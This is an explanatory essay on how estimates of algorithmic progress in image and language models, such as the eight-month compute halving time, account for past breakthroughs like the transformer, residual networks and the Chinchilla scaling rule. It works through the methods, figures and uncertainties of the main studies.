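# Are transformers and other past breakthroughs already counted in measured algorithmic progress?

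## What does a compute halving time measure?

In machine learning, algorithmic progress means improvement in methods and training data that lets developers reach a given level of performance with less computation. Researchers usually express its speed as a halving time, which is how long these improvements take to halve the training compute needed to reach that level. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the halving time for language models was roughly eight months from 2012 to 2023.

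Those years include 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models. Forecasters who use the eight-month figure therefore need to know which breakthroughs it already reflects. If the transformer helped produce that figure, a forecaster who extends the trend and then multiplies by ten for future breakthroughs may be counting breakthroughs twice. It could also be a mistake to add nothing on the assumption that the trend already covers them. The trend may contain one very large advance, and a single past case is weak evidence that the next will arrive on schedule.

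### Loss, effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A model's loss is its average error in that prediction, so lower is better. (Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss.) A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from a model's parameter count and the amount of training data. Ho and colleagues start from the version that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

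L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the formula also relates loss to compute.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference year, so better algorithms count as if the developer had more compute. In an early example, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured a 25-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2018. The compute in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 7.5 million-fold. The comparison is with a hypothetical developer who takes the methods of 2012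 and adds compute, parameters, data and some tuning, but no new ideas. Some papers report a "doubling time of effective compute" from algorithms, which equals the halving time because effective compute doubles whenever the compute requirement halves.

Halving times describe a whole field over years. For a single innovation the matching quantity is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match what the innovation achieves. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

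1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the innovation.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the innovation.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would reach that second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5. Davidson and colleagues point out that this does not make the innovation as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra training compute tends to help across many tasks, while an innovation may help on only a few. The gain can also change with the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore write the gain as a function of compute instead of a single number. An innovation is scale-dependent if its gain varies with compute.

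A compute-equivalent gain can be expressed as a number of halvings. A gain of 8 is three halvings, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. At one halving every eight months, that equals two years of average progress.

### The networks and the stages of training

The best language models of 2012 were recurrent networks, which, according to Epoch AI, struggled to form coherent sentences. A recurrent network processes text one token at a time, updating a fixed-size internal state that holds everything it retains of the text so far. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves the state, so that information survives over longer stretches. A transformer replaces the running state with an attention mechanism, which compares each token directly with the other tokens in view and weights them by relevance. In training, a transformer can process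 all positions in a text at the same time, which suits chips built for parallel work, whereas a recurrent network has to process them in order.

Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model spends weeks or months learning to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training adapts the model in later stages, such as further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. Those steps use inference compute, which is the compute a trained model needs to produce answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training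 and extra inference compute, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pre-training runs.

A compute halving time includes only training compute, so it leaves out any increase in the compute needed to run a model. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning behind post-training techniques typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training run, while some techniques increased inference compute a hundredfold. The 2024 language-model estimate leaves out post-training altogether.

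### Converting between halving times and yearly factors

Some studies publish a halving time and others a yearly factor. If the halving time is h months, the compute requirement falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year. A halving time of eight months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^1.5, or 2.83. The halving time in months equals 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly factor, so a yearly factor of 3 means a halving time of 7.6 months.

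| Halving time | Fall in required compute per year | Fall over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.68 times | about 108 times |
| 9 months | 2.52 times | about 4,100 times |
| 8.4 months | 2.69 times | about 7,400 times |
| 8 months | 2.83 times | about 11,600 times |
| 7.5 months | 3.03 times | about 22,000 times |
| 4.64 months | 6 times | about 10 million times |

Small differences in halving time produce large differences in total progress over many years. A halving time of 7.5 months gives 14.4 halvings in nine years, or a reduction in compute of about 22,000-fold, the total that the 2024 study gives for 2014 to 2023. At 8.4 months, the central estimate from the same study's preferred model, the nine-year total is only a third as large. Gundlach and colleagues attach the 22,000-fold figure to 2012–2023, and over those eleven years it would imply a halving time of 9.2 months. Long-run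 multiples like these are best read as restatements of a rate, with its uncertainty magnified. The 95% confidence interval on the eight-month figure runs from about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to compute requirements falling by a factor of between 5.3 and 1.8 a year.

### Two ways to estimate the rate

One approach is to fix a score and track the least compute needed to reach it over time. Hernandez and Brown used the score of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, which reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, when allowed five guesses per image. They trained later architectures from public code and calculated the compute each one needed to match AlexNet by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images processed up to that point. The trend follows the lowest total at each date, which fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a halving time of 16 months.

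This approach needs almost no theory, but its result depends heavily on which score is chosen as the threshold. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows that the estimated pace can vary by around a factor of ten between an easy threshold and a hard one. Early models reach an easy threshold with a modest increase in compute, which makes algorithms look unimportant, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. The problem is milder for language models. When Ho and colleagues tried this approach in an appendix to the 2024 study, the halving time was 14.9 months with Megatron-LM as the reference model and 5.9 months with GPT-2.

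Too little data can make the estimate badly wrong. A newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and reached similar performance with around a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model of performance on compute and date, using every model in the dataset whatever its score. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for images. For language, Ho and colleagues collected published results for some 231 models and let the parameters and data in the scaling law grow in effect with the calendar:

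effective N = N × exp(a × (year − reference year))

with a matching expression for D. The fit looks for the values of a and its counterpart that best explain why a model from a later year has a lower loss than an older model with the same N and D. Each value implies a doubling time, and the two combine, because compute is proportional to N times D. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8. The actual fit gives 8.4 months.

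This method can handle a wide spread of scores, which is a real advantage. But the formula has to be right, and this one assumes a single constant rate for the whole period, so it produces a smooth trend whether or not progress was smooth. It also assumes that all developers at a given date are equally good, which the Epoch AI essay calls clearly false. The essay cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could make the rate as much as nine times slower. Better algorithms and bigger budgets also arrived together, so their effects can't be cleanly separated in the data.

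Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, try to get around that last problem. They first combine results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. Then they estimate how much a given increase in compute raises capability by comparing models within single families of Meta's Llama models, which share a recipe but differ in scale. They attribute the remaining improvement at the frontier over time to algorithms and data. Their central estimate is that required compute falls sixfold per year, but depending on the Llama family used, the estimate ranges from no fall to fiftyfold. The direction of the trend is fairly secure, but its rate is known only to within a factor of several, and any claim that the rate does or does not include a particular breakthrough has to hold despite that uncertainty.

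### What a break in the trend would look like

A constant halving time appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A structural break is a point where the line shifts level, changes slope, or both. A level shift is a one-time jump, after which the trend resumes its old rate, while a slope change is a lasting change in the rate.

Suppose a field has an eight-month halving time, and an innovation with a compute-equivalent gain of 8 arrives overnight. Two years later the field has had six halvings, three from the innovation and three from ordinary progress. A second field with no such innovation, but whose halving time drops from eight months to four, also has six halvings in two years. Comparing only the start and end of that period would not distinguish the two cases. After four years, the first field has had nine halvings and the second twelve, so they differ by a factor of eight,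 and the gap keeps widening. This difference matters for forecasts because a level shift raises the starting point of a projection, while a slope change raises everything after it by more each year.

### Three senses of "counted"

The statement that measured progress already counts the transformer can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different.

"Already counted" can mean that transformers are in the data. After preprocessing, the 2024 study's dataset held 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks. Hernandez and Brown, however, measure progress starting from AlexNet, so their 44-fold figure excludes any advance AlexNet itself made over earlier systems.

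A breakthrough can also be "counted" in the sense that its gain is included in the measured rate, so the fitted halving time would have been longer without it. For example, a halving time of 7.5 months gives 14.4 halvings over nine years. An innovation worth a factor of 8 would account for three of those halvings, and removing it would lengthen the halving time to about 9.5 months. The rate may not include the full gain even if the data include models that use the innovation. If those models also had the largest compute budgets, a regression can attribute part of the innovation's benefit to compute.

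The strongest meaning is that the rate predicts future breakthroughs. This requires advances of similar size to keep arriving about as often as they did in the sample, which no fit to past data can establish. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that future progress could be slower if researchers have already found the easy gains, or faster if investment grows. Even if the long-run average holds, a smooth rate predicts short periods poorly. For example, one eightfold gain in nine years averages out to a doubling every three years. A forecaster using that average would predict a doubling over the next three years, but the outcome is more likely to be either no such breakthrough or the full eightfold gain.

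The Epoch AI essay lists the move from LSTMs to transformers and the release of the first reasoning models as two examples of the same kind of progress. But the data behind the eight-month figure end in 2023, before the first reasoning models, and exclude post-training by design, so the fitted rate does not include reasoning models. A forecaster who says the eight-month trend already covers reasoning models can only mean that the trend predicted them.

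## Which breakthroughs are inside the estimates for image models?

Researchers measured algorithmic progress on images before they measured it on language. When Ho and colleagues began their language-model study, there were few earlier estimates for machine learning, and they adapted the second of the two image studies described here. Both image studies are now old. The first has data up to 2019, and the second came out in 2022.

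The obvious candidates for breakthroughs in those years are two new architectures, the residual network of 2015 and the vision transformer of 2020. Most leading image models of the 2010s were convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across a picture. The residual network added shortcut connections that carry a layer's input around that layer unchanged, which made it possible to train very deep networks. The vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language transformer processes tokens.

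### Five records in seven years

Hernandez and Brown compared 16 networks and found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Only five of the networks lowered the record for the least compute needed. OpenAI, which published the study, dated each of them, so the rate of progress at each step can be calculated.

| Record-setter | Date | Gain over previous record | Gain over AlexNet | Months since previous record | Halving time for this step alone |
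|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 4.3 times | 4.3 times | 27.5 | 13 months |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 2.6 times | 11 times | 31 | 23 months |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 1.9 times | 21 times | 2.5 | 3 months |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 1.2 times | 25 times | 12 | 47 months |
| EfficientNet | May 2019 | 1.8 times | 44 times | 11 | 13 months |

The halving time for a single step ranges from three months to almost four years. An analyst calculating the overall halving time in March 2017, when GoogLeNet's record had stood for two and a half years, would have gotten about 27 months. The same calculation in July would have given 14 months. The 16-month figure is a fair average over the seven years, but it doesn't describe any particular stretch very well.

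The models also saved computation in different ways. GoogLeNet needed 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, but it reached the target after 8 passes through the training images instead of 90. ShuffleNet's largest saving was in operations per image, which fell by a factor of 5.5.

Some measurement choices affect the estimates as much as the inventions do. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the total gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. They also smoothed the learning rate schedule (the learning rate governs how far each update moves the network's weights) for every network except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency two- to fourfold, more than some record-setters gained over their predecessors.

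Hernandez and Brown credit the overall improvement to five things: sparser connections, batch normalization, residual connections, automated architecture search and better choices of network size. Batch normalization stabilises training by rescaling the values passing between layers, and its inventors reported a 14-fold saving at a different accuracy level. Such figures can't safely be multiplied together, because gains can combine unpredictably. Hernandez and Brown did not remove each feature in turn to measure its contribution, so their division of the credit is informed opinion.

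### A breakthrough that set no record

The residual network is missing from the table. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer version, needed 1.9 times as much compute as GoogLeNet to match AlexNet. A wider version needed more compute than AlexNet did.

The reason is that AlexNet's score was too low a target for ResNet-50. Fully trained, ResNet-50 puts the right label among its five guesses 92.9% of the time, against AlexNet's 79.1%, and it is much larger than a network needs to be to reach the lower score. When Hernandez and Brown shrank it, the compute it needed fell by a factor of 2.1, which would put it slightly ahead of GoogLeNet. An advance that mainly raises the level a field can reach may hardly affect a measure of the compute needed to reach an old one.

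Residual connections enter the 44-fold figure indirectly, because ShuffleNet and EfficientNet both use them. Hernandez and Brown roughly estimate that if sparsity contributed a factor of 4.3 to ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain, batch normalization and residual connections together contributed the remaining factor of 5.8. They don't separate the contributions of those two.

Hernandez and Brown also used ResNet-50's accuracy as the target and found a 10-fold efficiency gain by 2019, with a halving time of 17 months. That is close to the main series' 16 months, but OpenAI's list gives compute figures for the same comparison (17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days, a unit equal to one day's work at a trillion operations per second) that imply a gain of about 23-fold. A series that begins with ResNet-50 also leaves out whatever ResNet-50 contributed, just as the main series leaves out AlexNet's contribution.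 Hernandez and Brown suspect that these omissions are large, and suggest that the first system to achieve something new may be 100 or more times as efficient as scaling up its predecessors.

### The transformer in translation

The same study covers the transformer in a separate comparison, on English-to-French translation. The baseline is Seq2Seq, a recurrent system from 2014 that took about 4.0 × 10^19 operations to train. The smaller of the two original transformers, from 2017, used 3.3 × 10^18 operations in its full training run and passed Seq2Seq's score about a fifth of the way through, so it needed about 61 times fewer operations to reach that score.

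The 61-fold gain in translation over three years is 5.9 halvings, or one about every 6 months, compared with one every 16 months for ImageNet. At the ImageNet rate, the gain over the same period would have been only 4.8-fold, so the gain in translation was nearly 13 times as large.

This comparison has only two data points, though, and the second is the breakthrough itself, so the six-month figure is weak evidence of the field's ordinary pace. The gain also includes everything else that changed between 2014 and 2017. Part of it may come from a baseline that used a lot of compute, since OpenAI lists Seq2Seq as an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks. A second comparison uses a more recent baseline, Google's 2016 translation system GNMT. About a year later, the larger version of the original transformer matched GNMT's score with one-ninth of the compute, a halving time of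 roughly 4 months. This gain is probably closer to the transformer's own contribution, although the target score was higher and the two results aren't strictly comparable.

None of this affects the 16-month figure. Hernandez and Brown calculated it from image models alone, and all of their record-setting models were convolutional networks, so it does not count the transformer.

### The nine-month estimate

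Erdil and Besiroglu used published results instead of retraining old networks. Their dataset extends one from *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) and lists the ImageNet accuracy, training compute and number of training images for 124 models. They took at most three models from any paper. They left out re-implementations of earlier models, which might benefit from newer software, and models found by automated architecture search, which may scale differently. Leaving out the architecture-search models should exclude EfficientNet, the last record-setter in the older study.

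Their formula treats accuracy as the product of two terms, one for compute and one for data:

accuracy = σ(compute term) × σ(data term)

compute term = constant + a × (year − 2012) + b × log(training compute)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The data term has the same form as the compute term. Random error accounts for the gap between the formula and each model's actual score. The coefficient a measures how much a year of better algorithms adds, and b measures how much extra compute adds. The halving time is 0.693 × b/a years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

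With the central estimates, a = 0.159 and b = 0.154, this comes to about 8 months. The published figure of 8.95 months is the average from refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data, and its 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.4 months. The compute requirement could therefore have fallen by a factor of between 1.4 and 10 each year. The interval contains both the older study's 16 months and the halving time of 10.8 months from a simpler check by Thompson and colleagues, who found that three years of algorithmic progress was equivalent to ten times the compute.

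Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why the central estimate is so much shorter than 16 months. The first is that AlexNet's score is a low target, but that can't be the whole explanation. In an appendix, they estimate halving times for fixed accuracy levels, this time counting only a model's first guess. The halving time is already 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, and falls only to 5.4 months at 84%, though it drops to 0.67 months at 88%, close to the best models of the time. Their second reason is that retraining old networks with modern software hides improvements in the software. Different samples of models probably matter too.

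### What the attribution to algorithms means

The comparisons that Erdil and Besiroglu publish include residual networks, such as ResNet-50 and the later ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L, and vision transformers, such as ViT-H/14 and ViT-e. The paper doesn't report how many models use each architecture, so it isn't clear how much transformers affect the fit.

The study uses Shapley values to divide the improvement between an old model and a new one among algorithms, compute and data. The calculation switches the year (which represents algorithms), the compute and the data from the old model's values to the new model's, one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. Each factor's share is the average rise in predicted accuracy from switching it.

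| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no change |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |

As a rough overall division, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, give 45% to algorithms, 45% to compute and 10% to data.

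The calculation uses only the year, the compute and the number of images, not the architecture, so the first row does not isolate the contribution of residual connections. A mediocre network with the same date, compute and dataset as ResNet-50 would get the same 64.9%. The low algorithmic share between ResNet-50 and ViT-H/14 likewise reflects large growth in compute and data, and is not evidence that the vision transformer was a minor invention.

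The formula has no separate terms for residual networks or transformers, and the paper reports no test for a jump. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too few models, most of them from the later years. They write that, with enough models from each year, they would have preferred to estimate a separate efficiency level for every year, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace was actually constant. Even with the simpler formula, quite different sets of coefficients sometimes fitted the data about equally well.

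### Which advances count, and in what sense

Both studies include residual connections in their data, but only the second includes vision transformers. Neither measures the advance that AlexNet itself made, although many people would call it the largest breakthrough in the field.

GoogLeNet's gain is fairly clearly inside the measured rate. Its 4.3-fold step makes up 2.1 of the 5.5 halvings in the 44-fold fall. Without that step, and with the later ones unchanged, the halving time would have been 25 months instead of 16, assuming that later designers would not have found the same saving themselves. The gain from residual connections is partly inside the rate, through the later networks that use them.

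The nine-month rate should include some of the gain from residual networks and vision transformers, to the extent that these models scored higher than their compute and data alone would predict. The rate doesn't show how much they contributed. The vision transformer is the more doubtful case, because its best-known versions also used very large amounts of compute and training data, which may explain some of their performance. Its advantage may also depend on scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a miniature vision transformer performed poorly when he gave it only the compute of a convolutional network from 1989. An innovation like that could greatly improve the best models while barely reducing the compute needed to match AlexNet's score.

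Neither record is long enough to predict future breakthroughs. Suppose that large advances arrive at random, once every ten years on average. A seven-year window would then contain none about half the time, one about a third of the time, and two or more otherwise. The same process could therefore produce very different halving times, depending on when the measurement began. Hernandez and Brown decline to say whether their trend will continue.

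A longer record would help. OpenAI planned to build one with *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of efficiency records to which it invited other researchers to add. OpenAI last changed the list in June 2020, and its image records still end with EfficientNet. Epoch AI, which published the nine-month estimate, has since concentrated on language models and general capabilities. Its list of work on algorithmic progress, *AI software progress*, has ten items dated August 2025 to September 2026, and none is about the rate for image models.

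## How does the main estimate for language models count the transformer?

Unlike the two image studies, the language-model study by Ho and colleagues has a separate term for a new architecture. It estimates both an overall halving time and the gain from the transformer alone, measured in compute. These estimates come from different fits to the same data, so it isn't obvious that the first includes the second.

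The study also has two versions, a March 2024 preprint and a revision for the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2024. Several numbers that forecasters quote changed between them.

### The models behind the estimate

The dataset began with perplexity scores for about 410 language models, mostly from 226 papers. Ho and colleagues evaluated 25 models themselves. The scores come from three standard tests. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 use Wikipedia articles and share a test set, while Penn Treebank is an older English corpus. About 231 models had the score, publication date, parameter count and training dataset size that the formula needs.

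The main estimate excludes models that look up text in an outside store, compressed models, models found by automated architecture search and models that learn from another model's outputs, because these probably scale differently. It also includes at most three models from any one paper, because their results are correlated and could make the estimate look more certain than it is.

Most of the models are small by current standards. Among those with known training compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, compared with the study's figure of 10^25 for frontier training runs. The data are also sparsest before 2017, when the transformer appeared, so any comparison of progress before and after that year relies on little data for the earlier period.

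### From coefficients to a halving time

In the formula, effective parameters and effective data each grow as exp(rate × years). For data, the fit produces β_data, which measures how quickly the data-dependent part of the loss falls as the dataset grows, and β_year, which measures how quickly that part falls as the years pass. Dividing β_year by β_data gives the yearly growth rate of effective data, and a matching pair of coefficients gives the rate for parameters.

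In the preprint, β_year is 0.036 and β_data is 0.040. Their ratio is 0.9, so effective data grow by a factor of e^0.9, or 2.46, each year. The corresponding coefficients for parameters, 0.004 and 0.068, give a factor of 1.06. Multiplying 2.46 by 1.06 gives 2.6 a year, or a halving time of 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months is the median from refitting the formula to many resamples of the data. The same arithmetic with the conference version's coefficients gives 6.6 months, against a published median of 6.1.

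Nearly all the measured progress therefore appears as better use of data, and almost none as better use of parameters. This split is not reliable, even though it might seem odd mainly because the period's most famous advance was a network design. Ho and colleagues report that neither yearly coefficient is statistically significant by itself. When one comes out high in a resample, the other tends to come out low, and only their combined effect is reasonably stable.

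The formula also can't separate better algorithms from better training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

### The constant rate is an assumption

In the main formula, efficiency depends only on the date, and Ho and colleagues assume that it grows exponentially. An LSTM and a transformer from the same month, with equal numbers of parameters and equal datasets, get the same predicted loss, and any real difference between them is treated as error. If the transformer had delivered an eightfold gain overnight in 2017, the fitted growth rate would be somewhat higher, but it would still be constant from 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues separately tested formulas with cut-off years and with exponents that change over time, but the headline rate comes from the main formula,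 which includes neither.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants (15 formulas, each with six settings of a penalty on large coefficients) by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred formula explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out results, which might look like evidence for steady progress.

Much of that success comes from parameters and data, however, and some of the rest can be achieved without using dates. The average squared error is 0.063 for a version without dates and 0.047 for the preferred formula, which adds a smooth trend over time. A third version, also without dates, gives transformers their own scaling exponents and has an error of 0.057. Identifying which models are transformers therefore brings nearly two-fifths of the improvement that comes from adding the trend. Transformers are also the later models,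 so the transformer label and the date each partly stand in for the other.

The assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms at a given date can also bias the estimated rate of progress. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this happens if a developer's algorithms influence how much data it uses. If developers with better algorithms also train on more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data, and the estimated rate is too low. If they train on less data because their algorithms need less, the estimated rate is too high.

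Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dates and dataset sizes from the language-model study and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which nobody has measured.

The claim that the published rate could be nine times too fast comes from comparing two estimates of the exponent on data, about 0.37 from controlled experiments and about 0.04 from Ho and colleagues. The rate is the yearly coefficient divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill describes this as a first-pass argument, because the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues suggest that one reason is that steep and shallow scaling laws look much alike over the range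 of compute that most of their models cover.

The transformer may well have also biased the estimate the other way, making estimated progress too slow, if developers of transformers used bigger datasets than developers of recurrent networks did in the same year. Both biases could be present, and the published data don't show which is larger.

### What changed between the two versions

| Estimate | March 2024 preprint | Conference version |
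|---|---|---|
| Halving time, preferred formula | 8.4 months (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (90%: 3.3 to 11.3) |
| Halving time, several formulas pooled | 7.8 months (95%: 1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (90%: 1.7 to 22.5) |
| Transformer's compute-equivalent gain | 7.2 times (95%: 3.3 to 45.7) | 9.6 times (90%: 4.3 to 34.5) |
| Gain from the Chinchilla scaling rule | 1.75 to 4 times | 1.25 to 1.6 times |
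| Halving time, non-transformers only | 8.8 months (95%: −30.6 to 34.8) | 90% interval: −11.7 to 8.0 months |

Between the preprint and the conference version, Ho and colleagues rechecked the data and corrected the errors they found. The preprint combines the ten variants that predicted best. The conference version instead combines different formulas, each with its best penalty setting, to reflect more of the disagreement among the formulas.

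The intervals in the table are not directly comparable, because the preprint gives 95% intervals and the conference version gives 90% intervals. At 95%, the newer interval for the preferred formula runs from 2.4 to 14.8 months, so the revised estimate is less certain than the original.

The conference version has some slips. In the figure that plots both halving times, the legend swaps the medians, giving 7.5 months for the preferred formula and 6.1 for the pooled result. The main text also labels the pooled interval as 95%, but Ho and colleagues give it as 90% in the abstract.

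Both versions keep "approximately every 8 months" as the headline halving time, which is a fair summary of the pooled result, but the preferred formula now implies considerably faster progress. At a halving time of 6.1 months, required compute falls 3.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold at 8.4 months. Over nine years, it would fall about 210,000-fold at the faster rate and 7,400-fold at the slower one.

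The choice of how to count training data has an effect of similar size. The main estimate counts each piece of text once, however many times the model reads it, and some papers in the dataset report between 100 and 1,000 passes over the same text. Counting every token processed reduces the conference version's halving time from 6.1 months to 3.0, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 22. Discounting repeated text gives 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how the analyst treats models whose number of passes is unknown. There is good reason to discount repetition, because rereading the same text helps less each time. Ho and colleagues say they counted each text once for simplicity.

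### A separate term for the transformer

To estimate the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues added one number to the formula:

loss of a transformer = σ(γ) × (loss that the formula predicts for any other network)

The function σ keeps the multiplier between 0 and 1. A multiplier of 0.9 would mean that transformers have 10% lower loss than other networks with the same date, parameters and data. In the fit to the dataset's 103 transformers and 127 other models, the estimated reduction was 5.4%, with a 90% interval from 3.8% to 6.9%.

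For a model with a loss of 3, a 5.4% fall brings the loss to 2.84 and lowers perplexity by 15%, from about 20 to 17. Ho and colleagues equate one year of algorithmic progress with a reduction in perplexity of about 10%, so on this scale the transformer was worth roughly a year and a half of progress.

To convert the reduction into compute, they calculated the difference in predicted loss between a transformer and another network with the same parameters and data, then worked out how large a change in parameters and data would produce that difference. The compute-equivalent gain is 9.6 for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and 8.4 for one of 10^22.

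A small difference in loss converts to a large difference in compute because the fitted scaling curve is very flat. A 9.6-fold gain is about 3.3 doublings of compute, so each doubling must lower loss by only about 1.7%. Without the transformer term, Ho and colleagues describe loss as falling roughly with the twentieth root of compute, or 3.4% per doubling. At that rate, the same 5.4% difference in loss would equal only a threefold increase in compute. The gain therefore depends at least as much on the estimated effect of scale as on how much transformers lowered loss.

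The study expresses the gain as a share of all algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023. Gains multiply, so the calculation uses logarithms:

log 9.6 / log 20,000 = 2.26 / 9.90 = 23%

The 20,000-fold figure is the 22,000-fold total from the extrapolated halving time, rounded down. Twenty-three percent of nine years is about two years. The phrase "nearly two years" appears in both versions of the study, though it fits the preprint's smaller gain and 20% share slightly better. If the total is held at 20,000, the 90% interval for the transformer's gain corresponds to a share of 15% to 36%.

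That total is doubtful. Ho and colleagues say they never observe a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, in their data. They think early researchers probably didn't train models large enough to reveal one. A halving time of 6.1 months implies a total of 210,000-fold, which would make the transformer's share 18%.

Other changes around the same time may have made the transformer look better than it was. Developers switched from whole words to pieces of words as tokens, which reduced one LSTM's perplexity by about 30%. At a loss of 3, that is a 12% fall in loss, more than twice the transformer's estimated effect. Ho and colleagues warn that this one-time change could exaggerate progress from the first GPT model onwards. However, most models on each benchmark have vocabularies of similar size, and adjusting the formula for vocabulary gives an overall halving time of 5.5 months, close to the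 main result. This adjustment checks the overall rate, but not the transformer's gain.

The 9.6 figure may also be too low. Transformers may be better than recurrent networks at using long texts, and the study does not adjust for how much text each model could process at once. Transformers also suit parallel hardware, so they probably made it practical to spend more on training, and the formula counts that spending as compute. Three of the alternative formulas gave notably larger gains.

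Another limitation is that the fixed multiplier lets the compute-equivalent gain change only a little with scale, so the gain can't be near zero for small models and enormous for large ones. The gain at 10^25 FLOP is also an extrapolation, since 90% of the models with known compute used less than about 10^22 FLOP. Ho and colleagues note elsewhere that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale. Experiments from 2025 put the transformer's gain at the frontier far higher. For measuring particular innovations, Ho and colleagues recommend experiments over their own method.

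### The Chinchilla scaling rule

The other advance the study measures is a rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that favoured very large networks and relatively little text. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should use much more data for a network of a given size, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this.

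Ho and colleagues took the lowest loss reachable under the older rule with a given amount of compute, and calculated how much less compute the newer rule would need to match it. In the preprint, the saving is a factor of two to four for frontier models, which Epoch AI equates with 8 to 16 months of progress. In the conference version, it is only a factor of 1.25 for a model the size of GPT-2 and 1.6 for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. If the compute needed halves every eight months, that is about three to five months of progress. The revised figures should replace the preprint's, which still circulate.

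The measured halving time probably doesn't include this gain. The formula takes parameters and data as separate inputs, so if a developer divides the same budget between them better, it predicts a lower loss regardless of the date. The yearly trend measures only the improvement that parameters and data don't explain. This study should therefore mostly count the Chinchilla rule as scaling, although most people would call it algorithmic progress.

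### The trend without transformers

The most direct way to find out how much the transformer matters to the rate is to fit the formula to non-transformers alone. Ho and colleagues tried this, which roughly halved the data. In the preprint, the central estimate is 8.8 months, close to the 8.4 months for all models. One possible reading is that the rest of the field progressed at the usual rate without transformers.

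The estimates are too uncertain to show what the trend would have been without the transformer. The preprint's 95% interval for the halving time runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months, and the conference version's 90% interval runs from −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative halving time means that models became less efficient over time. No progress corresponds to an infinitely long halving time, not to zero months, so an interval from −11.7 to 8.0 months, read literally, includes very rapid progress and very rapid decline but leaves out slow progress.

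Even a precise result would not have fully answered the question. Researchers moved from recurrent networks to transformers after 2017, and some would presumably have found other improvements if the transformer had not existed. Later non-transformer models come from a part of the field that most developers had left.

### Progress outside the estimate

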